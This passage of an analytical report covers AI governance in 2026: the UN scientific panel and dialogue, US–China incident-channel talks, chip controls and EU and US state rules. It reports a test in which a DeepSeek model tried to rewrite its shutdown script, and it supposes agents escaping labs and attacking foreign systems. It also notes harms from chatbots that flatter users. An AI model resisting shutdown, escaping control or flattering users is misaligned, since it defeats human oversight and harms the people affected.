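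Yoshua Bengio had told the same meeting that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to build systems that reliably follow instructions. China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, asked for an international consensus on governing AI. Kratsios said the United States would help its partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on secure American infrastructure, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

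The United States acted on this position in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. The American representative requested a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

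The Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that Russia, China, many developing countries and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. Absences are common at the UN, so it would be wrong to count them as support or opposition.

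The charge of overreach does not fit the panel's mandate well, because the panel summarises research and cannot recommend policies, let alone regulate anyone. Two of its members are American, the most any country can have. But the administration had some reason to expect that a scientific panel would lead to rules, because the UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990 and governments adopted a climate treaty two years later.

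### What the panel found

The members serve until February 2029. Their co-chairs are Bengio, who also leads the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel published a preliminary report shortly before the first dialogue.

The report contains a stronger warning than any summit declaration since Bletchley Park. The panel wrote that AI could "cause catastrophic harm" through its own behaviour or human misuse, according to UNOG Newsroom's *AI Governance* (2026). The panel also thought AI was developing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt.

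According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the main findings, the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. At that rate, their capacity grows between threefold and eightfold in a year, so the panel's annual reports may be out of date soon after they appear. Its shorter briefs could help, but the first three planned will cover the environment, child safety and how well different forms of governance work.

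The panel also documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots that flatter their users or agree with them too readily. Its findings on inequality between countries include an estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. The panel argued that access to AI products would not close this gap, because countries also need to be able to influence how companies develop the technology. This position is closer to the Chinese resolution of 2024 than to the American offer of ready-made systems, although downloading a Chinese model also gives a country little influence over how the next one is developed.

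The panel said that governments need evidence to make good rules, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. It did not recommend a response. The co-chairs said that recommendations would politicise their work, and the panel's mandate would hardly have allowed them anyway.

### Is the panel independent?

Some governments had doubts about the panel's independence before it began work. Ukraine supported the panel's creation but abstained from the February vote on its members because Russia had nominated an expert who, according to the Ukrainian delegate, helped manage a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject one member without opposing the other 39.

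Britain wanted the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and settling disagreements. After the preliminary report came out, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three other researchers argued in Tech Policy Press that it did not establish the panel's independence.

The rules on nationality and conflicts of interest prevent any one government or company from filling the panel with its own people. They do less to prevent subtler pressure, since governments can nominate candidates, companies can donate money, and the Assembly decides whether the panel continues. Publishing the panel's procedures, as Britain requested, would let outsiders check whether such interests had affected a report. The panel wrote bluntly about catastrophic harm, which is some evidence that governments did not weaken its findings, because many of the same governments had left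 that subject out of the New Delhi Declaration five months earlier.

### The first dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 UN members, and 163 sent delegations. The 3,000 participants included more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres opened the meeting by warning against letting AI "vibe-code" humanity's future, using slang for having AI write software without checking it closely.

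The United States took part despite its vote in February, but at a low level, with Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, as its speaker. She said that widespread adoption would bring AI's benefits, and that only voluntary cooperation between governments and companies was agile enough to keep AI secure. She argued that industry knew the state of AI development and government did not. This gap in knowledge is a good reason to involve companies, but it could equally justify a duty to report to the government, such as the one Trump had abolished.

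Strickland was milder than Kratsios. She spoke of "peaceful competition" and offered to spread the full American AI stack to partner countries, according to the automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. She hoped this would lead to bilateral diplomacy and did not propose any work for the UN.

China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI and wanted countries to focus on capacity-building. Ten days later, his government founded WAICO outside the UN. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026) gives his definition of digital sovereignty as the right of countries to choose AI products independently "without being coerced into taking sides". He did not name the United States, but it was pressing its allies to adopt its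 export controls. His definition differs from Kratsios's, which was about owning and using the best technology.

Roberto Viola, speaking for the EU and its 27 members, defended European rules as intervening only where the risk was too high, and offered to share the EU's experience. The EU's written statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), argues that governments were basing decisions on "projections, on advocacy, on competitive pressure", and that the panel could give them a common set of facts instead. The EU therefore considered it critical that the panel work free of outside influence.

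### Capacity first or safety first

The dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had spent six months collecting views and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

The speeches in Geneva help explain the governments' choice. Indonesia's minister, Meutya Hafid, summed up her position as "capacity before compliance". Pakistan's minister called inclusion without investment an empty promise, and Pakistan and Zimbabwe supported a global fund for AI that Guterres had proposed. Few developing countries expect to build a frontier model soon, so their near-term risk is losing the chance to use the technology.

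This ranking suits China, which has asked for the same priority since 2023. When the Assembly appointed the panel, China's delegate had urged its members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". But the ranking shows only what governments want most, not that they reject safety. Indonesia also wanted meaningful human oversight, and Bahrain said it was exploring a study for a global treaty on AI risks.

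The UN itself may find it hard to meet the demand for help. UN officials told the meeting that 66 parts of the organisation were running 623 AI projects, only 87 of which involved more than one part. The projects mostly produced tools and research and provided comparatively little training.

The dialogue ended without a declaration for governments to sign. Instead, the co-chairs described four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists as AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for international cooperation. This format let the United States attend without having to endorse or reject anything. It also means the convergence is the co-chairs' judgement, and no government has committed to it.

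### From the General Assembly to New York in 2027

Experts at a Brookings discussion later in July disagreed about the results. Several thought that the Global South had its first real opportunity to shape global governance of AI, while others found the debate too abstract. They doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents with open-weight models. When the Assembly met, even most EU members did not support the call to control frontier models.

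The second dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, under a new Secretary-General, because Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. It will be a harder test than the Geneva dialogue because its co-chairs have to hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. The United States will therefore have to decide whether to join a common text or oppose it.

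Governments will draw on these understandings when they review the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. They can also decide then whether to continue the panel and the dialogue. The February 2026 vote suggests that the United States could not end either alone, but as the largest contributor to the UN's budget, it could make them harder to fund.

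## Talks between Washington and Beijing, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China have also discussed AI directly, outside the summits and the UN. During Joe Biden's presidency, they held one round of official talks and agreed on one principle, that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. In September 2026, during Donald Trump's presidency, they set up a regular dialogue and agreed on a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. They did not say publicly what would count as an incident.

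| Date | Place | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Woodside, California | Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks |
| May 2024 | Geneva | One day of talks, no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Lima | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks |
| September 2026 | Washington | A dialogue and an incident channel |
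| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Humans involved in military decisions, according to the US side |

### The talks under Biden

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, near San Francisco, two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. They agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. They also restored high-level contacts between their armed forces, which China had broken off in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

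The talks took six months to arrange. On 14 May 2024, officials from the White House and the State Department met in Geneva with a Chinese delegation led by the foreign ministry's head of North American affairs. The Americans wanted to discuss technical risks and raised what they saw as Chinese misuse of AI. The Chinese officials protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and said the UN should be the main channel for governing the technology. US officials had said beforehand that their technology policies were not up for negotiation.

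That mismatch is probably the main reason there was no second round, though neither government has given a full explanation. In August 2024, when Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing, the Chinese government said the two sides would meet again on AI at a suitable time. But the American election was ten weeks away, and Biden left office without another round.

Biden and Xi reached one agreement on AI, at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this promise in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. Two months earlier, China had objected to a passage on the same subject in the Seoul document on military AI. It may have found the principle easier to accept from its main rival than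 in a text many other governments had drafted.

The Lima statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could still use AI to detect a missile launch or recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might simply follow the recommendation. The leaders did not define human control or say how it would be verified.

### Chip controls and the trade war

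The restrictions that China complained about in Geneva date from October 2022. The US government measures AI chips by their "total processing performance":

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip at the time, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992. The limit was 4,800, but it applied only to chips that could also exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia made a version for China with the same processing power but slower connections. In October 2023 Biden's officials dropped the condition about connections, and the limit then covered that version too. Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip for China, the H20, with a score of about 2,400.

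Trump first tightened the controls and then eased them. In April 2025 his administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. It reversed this in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers need. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200's total processing performance is about 15,800, more than six times the H20's.

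Biden's officials had defended export controls as a national security matter that was not open to negotiation. Under Trump, the US government became willing to bargain over them, and China used its control of rare earths to respond effectively. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, each side suspended some of its newest export restrictions for a year.

The easing has since become somewhat less valuable to China. The H200 was still the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence in November 2026, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had ordered few because they were trying to build their own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

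The US government was also tightening other controls again. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Renting lets a company train a model on a chip in Malaysia, for example, without importing it. A week later the department put Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies on its export blacklist, the Chinese business magazine Caixin reported.

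### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first American president to do so in nearly nine years. He and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", the White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they also agreed to start new talks on AI safety.

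CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argued that Xi's emphasis on stability was meant to prolong the trade truce, gain time and forestall new tariffs and export controls. Those aims would give China a reason to welcome talks on AI whatever it thought of their content. A more hopeful article from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) said the meeting had moved AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for dialogue.

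### The Washington agreement

On 20 September, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese trade negotiators in Manhattan on behalf of the US government. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they did not discuss chip controls. Leaving these out avoided the dispute that had dominated the Chinese side's contribution in Geneva.

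Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry counts the Manhattan meeting as the first AI dialogue between the two governments under their trade talks. The trade talks are a useful setting because Bessent and his counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, meet often and have direct access to their leaders. But trade negotiators are not specialists in AI safety, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI dialogue.

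The Chinese government was slower to confirm the alert system. On 24 September a New York Times reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China had agreed to an emergency line, as Bessent had said. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referred the question to the responsible department, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026). Xi's visit ended the next day, and both governments then announced the agreement.

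The two announcements are almost identical, as the quotations in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. Both provide for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese government said "in November". The White House also reported that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, but the Chinese text calls it AI.

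Neither announcement commits anyone to reduce a risk. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Xinhua reported that, two days after the announcement, Guo said China was willing to continue the dialogue and again stressed the central role of the UN. The two governments had agreed to talk but still held different views of what the talks should lead to.

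The governments also agreed to speed up work on communications between their armed forces in a crisis. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough at the summit but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating.

### What counts as an incident

The White House fact sheet does not define an incident. According to Stan, the American proposal in Manhattan concerned incidents that threaten national security. That still leaves many cases unclear, such as an AI agent escaping from a laboratory and breaking into foreign computers, criminals using an American model to attack a Chinese bank, researchers discovering that a popular open-weight model helps people make a biological weapon, or thieves stealing the weights of an unreleased model. Each government would want the other to report such incidents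 but might not want to disclose its own.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A message that something has gone wrong is of little use without details of the systems affected and how to stop the attack. But those details could reveal how a company's best model works or where a country's defences are weak.

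Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the talks and proposed an agenda for November in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two governments would first agree on what makes a risk "major" and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if one side failed to report. One person on the Chinese side said there had been too little time in September, so the governments planned to take up specific questions in November.

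Even with a definition, it would be hard for the two governments to warn each other quickly. Most advanced models belong to companies, so a government would usually need a report from a company before it could pass on a warning. Even the EU's code of practice gives developers at least two days to make a first report, while an AI agent attacking computers abroad could do most of its damage in the first hour.

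### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said Trump's next meeting with Xi would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China had not joined the Bletchley Park meeting on testing unreleased models.

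Xi and Trump met on 19 November during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He had used almost the same words in his 2023 initiative. Trump rejected global rules and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

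Bessent announced the most specific result in a television interview the next day. He called it one of the trip's major achievements, but his two descriptions of it differed in meaning. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later he said both sides agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

If a general ordered an attack using drones that choose their own targets, it would comply with the second, narrower version because a human launched the operation, but violate the first because no human took part in the decision to strike each target. The first version would go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons and anything the United States had accepted in Spain or at the UN. The second would hardly restrict either army, since no government is known to want machines to start wars on their own.

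The narrow version fits American policy better. On 21 November, two days after the leaders met, the United States was still among the countries that preferred voluntary norms at the UN conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting includes Xi's appeal for human control but no agreement on military AI. There is no joint text, so Bessent's remarks are the main evidence for the agreement.

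Meetings between the great powers, including the first between Xi, Trump and President Vladimir Putin of Russia, overshadowed the rest of the APEC summit, according to the Associated Press' *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). Xi called for deeper cooperation on AI in a speech to business leaders, and he urged the other leaders to keep trade and technology open. APEC's leaders had already adopted a joint AI initiative a year earlier.

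### Has the dialogue met?

The dialogue has met at least once, in Manhattan in September, which is why both governments called the November session the "next" exchange. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the session in Caixin as scheduled for that month. By early December neither government appears to have announced that a separate session had taken place.

Officials may have met without publicity, or the governments may regard the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the November exchange. In either case, the two governments have not published a definition of an incident, a procedure for the channel or a shared method of testing. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

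Abiri called the September agreement a good first step but pointed out that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He thought the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The Trump administration is unlikely to accept binding requirements of this kind in a negotiation with China, since it has refused them even at home. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods would be a voluntary version of Abiri's proposal.

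### The comparison with Cold War hotlines

Some commentators have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a pair of teleprinters. It was set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which the Americans had taken almost twelve hours to receive and decode one message from the Soviet leader. The two governments chose written messages because a translator can easily get a spoken sentence wrong.

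The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, by mistake, and President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft to investigate. He used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders why, so that they would not think the United States was intervening in the war.

An AI channel could do the same for a runaway agent. If an agent from an American laboratory broke into the control system of a Chinese power station, Chinese officials would see it as an American attack and might retaliate. American officials could use the channel to tell them quickly that it was an accident and explain how to shut the agent out. The Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe this, because a government that had ordered the attack could say the same thing. Technical evidence that China could check would make the explanation more credible.

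Earlier emergency lines between China and the United States did not always work. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Chinese government has sometimes refused contact as a form of protest, which defeats the purpose of a crisis line.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer model than the hotline. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. The AI agreement of 2026 has so far provided a line of communication but has not specified what each side must report.

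A hotline cannot limit an arms race. The Soviet Union had about 4,000 nuclear warheads when its hotline with Washington opened and about 40,000 in 1986. A separate treaty set the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, and both sides could check compliance by counting launch sites from satellites. Limits on AI would be harder to check, because satellites can see a large data centre but not what its chips are computing, and anyone with a copy of a model can make another. Neither government is currently asking for limits. When Trump agreed to the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

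### Why they distrust each other

American officials have several reasons to be cautious about the talks. Bessent said that Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. American developers also accuse Chinese competitors of training models on the outputs of American models, and intellectual property protection was one of the subjects planned for Xi's visit, according to Asia Times (2026). Some in Washington suspect that China uses talks to gain time while its companies catch up.

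Chinese officials also have reasons to be wary. The United States tightened its chip controls days before the Shenzhen meeting. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) reported that on 6 November He Lifeng had already expressed "serious concern" to Bessent about recent restrictions. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, but the company denied there were any. Asia Times described a common view in the Chinese media that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that it would tighten its controls anyway.

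Some American arguments for the talks may strengthen Chinese suspicions. Former US officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They were trying to persuade sceptics at home, but a Chinese official could read this as an admission that the talks are a way to gather intelligence.

This distrust makes some subjects much harder to discuss than others. Detailed results from testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks could help the other side attack. Advice on how to keep an AI agent from escaping its test environment reveals much less, and each country benefits if the other follows it. Talks that began with how to contain agents would therefore require less trust than talks that began with the abilities of the newest models.

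### Europe outside the room

Europeans complain that two governments are discussing risks that affect everyone. In October 2025 Trump announced his meeting with Xi as a meeting of the "G2". The economist Alicia García Herrero calls the result an "N-2 problem", one faced by every country except those two. The EU has no seat in the dialogue and no right to be warned through the channel.

The incidents of 2026 partly support the complaint. If a Chinese agent had used the wiki in Graz, as OpenAI's agents did, Beijing would at most have used the channel to warn Washington. The EU would have had to rely on its own law or on American officials choosing to pass the warning on.

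A hotline between two governments is still easier to agree on and faster to use than one between thirty. The original hotline also left out Western Europe, although a nuclear war would probably have begun there. France and Britain responded by setting up their own lines to Moscow within four years. The EU could ask Beijing and Washington for lines of its own. In return, it could offer the kind of reports that such a line would need, which the AI Act already requires developers to send it.

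## How far apart the three are, and why

The United States, China and the EU officially disagree on most questions of AI policy. They are closer in practice, because all three want their industries to adopt AI quickly and each has some legal or voluntary safety requirements for frontier models. The three are furthest apart on whether an international body should have any say.

### The positions in December 2026

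| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules for frontier models | No federal law; a voluntary accord with six companies; laws in some states | Binding rules for public AI services; mostly guidance on catastrophic risks | Binding duties for models above 10^25 training operations, with fines |
| Testing before release | Voluntary; up to 30 days' early access for the government | Compulsory assessment of public services, mainly of their content | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks; the AI Office can test models itself |
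| Open-weight models | Encourages them and leaves the decision to developers | Encourages them but is considering limits | Allows them, with lighter duties unless they pose systemic risk |
| A world body | Rejects any new one that could make rules | Founded WAICO and calls the UN the main channel | Supports the UN panel and dialogue |
| Exports | Promotes complete AI packages; restricts chips for China | Promotes open models and training; has proposed export controls on AI | Buys most of its advanced chips and models; sells the machines that make the chips |

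Some of these positions could soon change. Congress has not passed a federal AI law, but Senate negotiators want one that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. China's export controls were still a proposal in October.

### The case for real divergence

Comparisons of policy texts find deep differences in what the rules protect. Chinese regulators rank risk mainly by a system's capacity to shape political discourse, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), whereas the European law is more concerned with harm to individual rights. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) found common ground on transparency, safety and fairness, but concluded that the United States and the EU give more weight to individual rights, and China to society's interests and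 economic competitiveness. This contrast is partly out of date, because the paper's American sources include a draft standard from 2023 and the Trump administration also puts competitiveness first.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites two further comparisons. Wang and colleagues used a topic model, a statistical method that finds recurring themes in text, and found different philosophies in Chinese, European and American AI policies. Lim found that regulation was converging on safety and transparency but diverging in methods and international posture.

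The American and Chinese AI plans of July 2025 also differ in worldview. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans*, Konstantinos Komaitis contrasted a Chinese vision based on state control with an American one based on markets, private companies and alliances among democracies. He also expected Washington to work through the principles of the OECD and the G7. This part of his contrast is weak, because the American plan criticised the work of both organisations.

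The three also disagree about slowing AI down. Von der Leyen has endorsed a slowdown, while Trump wants to preserve America's lead. eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026), an AFP report, quotes analysts at the Oxford China Policy Lab who say a general pause remains outside mainstream Chinese policy. Some people in China see little reason to slow down when American export controls have already held the country back for years. European companies fear that American giants could use a slowdown to lock in their dominance.

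### The case for convergence in practice

Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* examines the same two plans of July 2025 and finds that the United States and China have largely the same goals. Both governments want to spread AI through the economy and support exports and open models, and both treat safety as a legitimate but secondary concern. Their positions on safety converged as Trump downgraded it and Chinese officials slowly began to write more about frontier risks. The American plan was still more specific, with a list of particular dangers and instructions for particular agencies to test for them.

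The comparison between the two plans is limited because Trump's was a programme for his own government, while the Chinese one was an appeal to other countries. But both governments have since acted similarly. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Within a month, Chinese officials had discussed limits on foreign access to their country's best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The Chinese government proposed its export controls that autumn. An opinion article in the same newspaper, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argued that the government was making clear that it could stop the flow of models, but was not doing so. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, also saw both governments tightening control over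 frontier AI.

China's support for open models was conditional even before this. When Xi called for "open source and openness" in July 2026, he also asked for security and control, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy requiring separate approval before it releases a model's weights, even if it has already approved the model for its own online service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will compare each model with the best model already available to download and with the leading closed models.

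Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script that would shut it down. The model tried in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and in 40% with them off. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without those filters.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, see a broader convergence on frontier safety policies, their term for the kind of safety framework that companies promised in Seoul. The EU's code of practice and the laws of California and New York all call for something of this kind. China's non-binding safety framework covers the same main dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. In February 2025 the Chinese government also added AI security incidents to its national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and infectious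 diseases.

But Zhang and colleagues recommend that China make such policies compulsory, which it has not done. They cite Siddiqui and colleagues, who analysed more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents and found that Chinese laboratories acknowledged tests for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted them. They also cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

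Governments can also use similar words for different policies. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) coded the contents of 74 national strategies. Of these, 68 supported ethical AI and 59 expressed an ambition to become a leader in AI, but only 23 had human rights as a goal and fewer than 30 focused on laws and regulation. The study covers only texts in English and does not compare the three powers directly. But when 92% of strategies endorse ethical AI, a government's endorsement reveals very little about what that government will do.

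### What the American states require

The federal government represents the United States abroad, but states have written the country's main binding rules for frontier AI. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it within 24 hours. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

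New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is nearly identical but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. It goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the White House accord, companies have only promised to hire auditors.

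These laws bring American practice much closer to the EU's. A company such as OpenAI has to prepare a similar document for both, although it sends the European one to the AI Office and publishes the Californian one. California's law also covers models that a company uses only internally, over which the AI Office's authority is uncertain. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that it remains unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) said it was too early to assess how the new laws in California, the EU and South Korea would affect actual risks.

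Trump has tried to stop state AI laws, including by an executive order in December 2025, but generally only Congress can override them, and it has repeatedly refused. Two drafts from 2026 would override state laws. One is the Senate proposal to let the government block unsafe models. The other, by a Republican and a Democrat in the House, would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

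The Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think this could lead to a federal standard and closer ties with Europe. But the new Congress could not easily change the American position on a world body, because the president conducts foreign policy. State laws do not soften that position either, because US states cannot vote at the UN or sign treaties.

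### Four explanations and the dates

The change of government in Washington explains the sharpest break. The United States led a UN resolution on safe AI in March 2024. It refused to sign the summit declaration in Paris three weeks after Trump took office, and in February 2026 it voted against appointing a UN scientific panel. Neither its companies nor its rivalry with China had changed nearly enough in those two years to account for the shift.

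Some of the divergence began before Trump succeeded Biden. China did not join the testing statement in November 2023 or sign the ministers' text in Seoul in May 2024, and France had widened the agenda of the Paris summit by July 2024. The change of president also does not explain why Trump's administration became more interested in testing in 2026, when new models proved capable of powerful cyberattacks.

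Rivalry for the lead in AI began too early to explain the change by itself. Biden restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, and all three powers still signed the Bletchley Declaration a year later. The rivalry does explain why China was outside the testing group from the start and why the chip controls stayed in place after a change of president. It may have grown stronger in January 2025, when DeepSeek showed how close Chinese developers had come to American ones. It explains little about the EU, whose main retreat was on rules for uses such as hiring rather than for frontier models.

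Companies' interests explain the positions on open models well. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese developers have much less computing power and capital than American ones. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese companies therefore release efficient models for free to win users, while most American companies earn more by selling access to closed ones. The Chinese government followed its companies' lead and made open models part of its diplomacy after DeepSeek's success.

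The timing of events in Europe is also consistent with commercial pressure. In July 2025, more than 40 chief executives asked for a delay to the AI Act, and the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus four months later. But governments have overruled their companies when they saw a threat to security. Nvidia lost sales because of the chip controls, Anthropic had to withdraw two models, and Chinese developers would lose foreign users if their government restricted exports.

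The weight the Chinese government gives to its companies' interests also varies. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) argues that Chinese policy moves between control and growth depending on how confident leaders are in the country's technology and how well the economy is doing. In 2025 confidence was high and the economy weak, the first time since 2017 that the two had moved in opposite directions. That could help explain why Chinese officials both promoted open models and considered restricting them in the same month of 2026.

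Competition for the support of poorer countries has mainly affected what the powers offer abroad. China appealed to these countries in October 2023, long before Trump returned to office, and again in its 2024 UN resolution. The United States created its exports programme in July 2025 and offered financing and volunteers in New Delhi. The competition has made the two countries' offers more alike. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council noted that the American package resembled the "AI in a Box" products that China's Huawei had long sold to governments. The competition has had much less influence on domestic rules, because a government can train foreign engineers regardless of what it requires of its own developers.

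### When rivals restrain themselves

Rivalry does not always lead to a race, and a simple game shows when it does. Two governments each choose either to race or to show restraint, for example by holding back a dangerous model until they have tested it. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for the government making the choice.

| | The other restrains itself | The other races |
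|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Suppose that racing alone is worth 3. This is less than mutual restraint, perhaps because a hastily built model would also endanger the country that built it. If a government thinks the other will restrain itself with probability p, its expected results are:

restrain: 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

race: 3 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p

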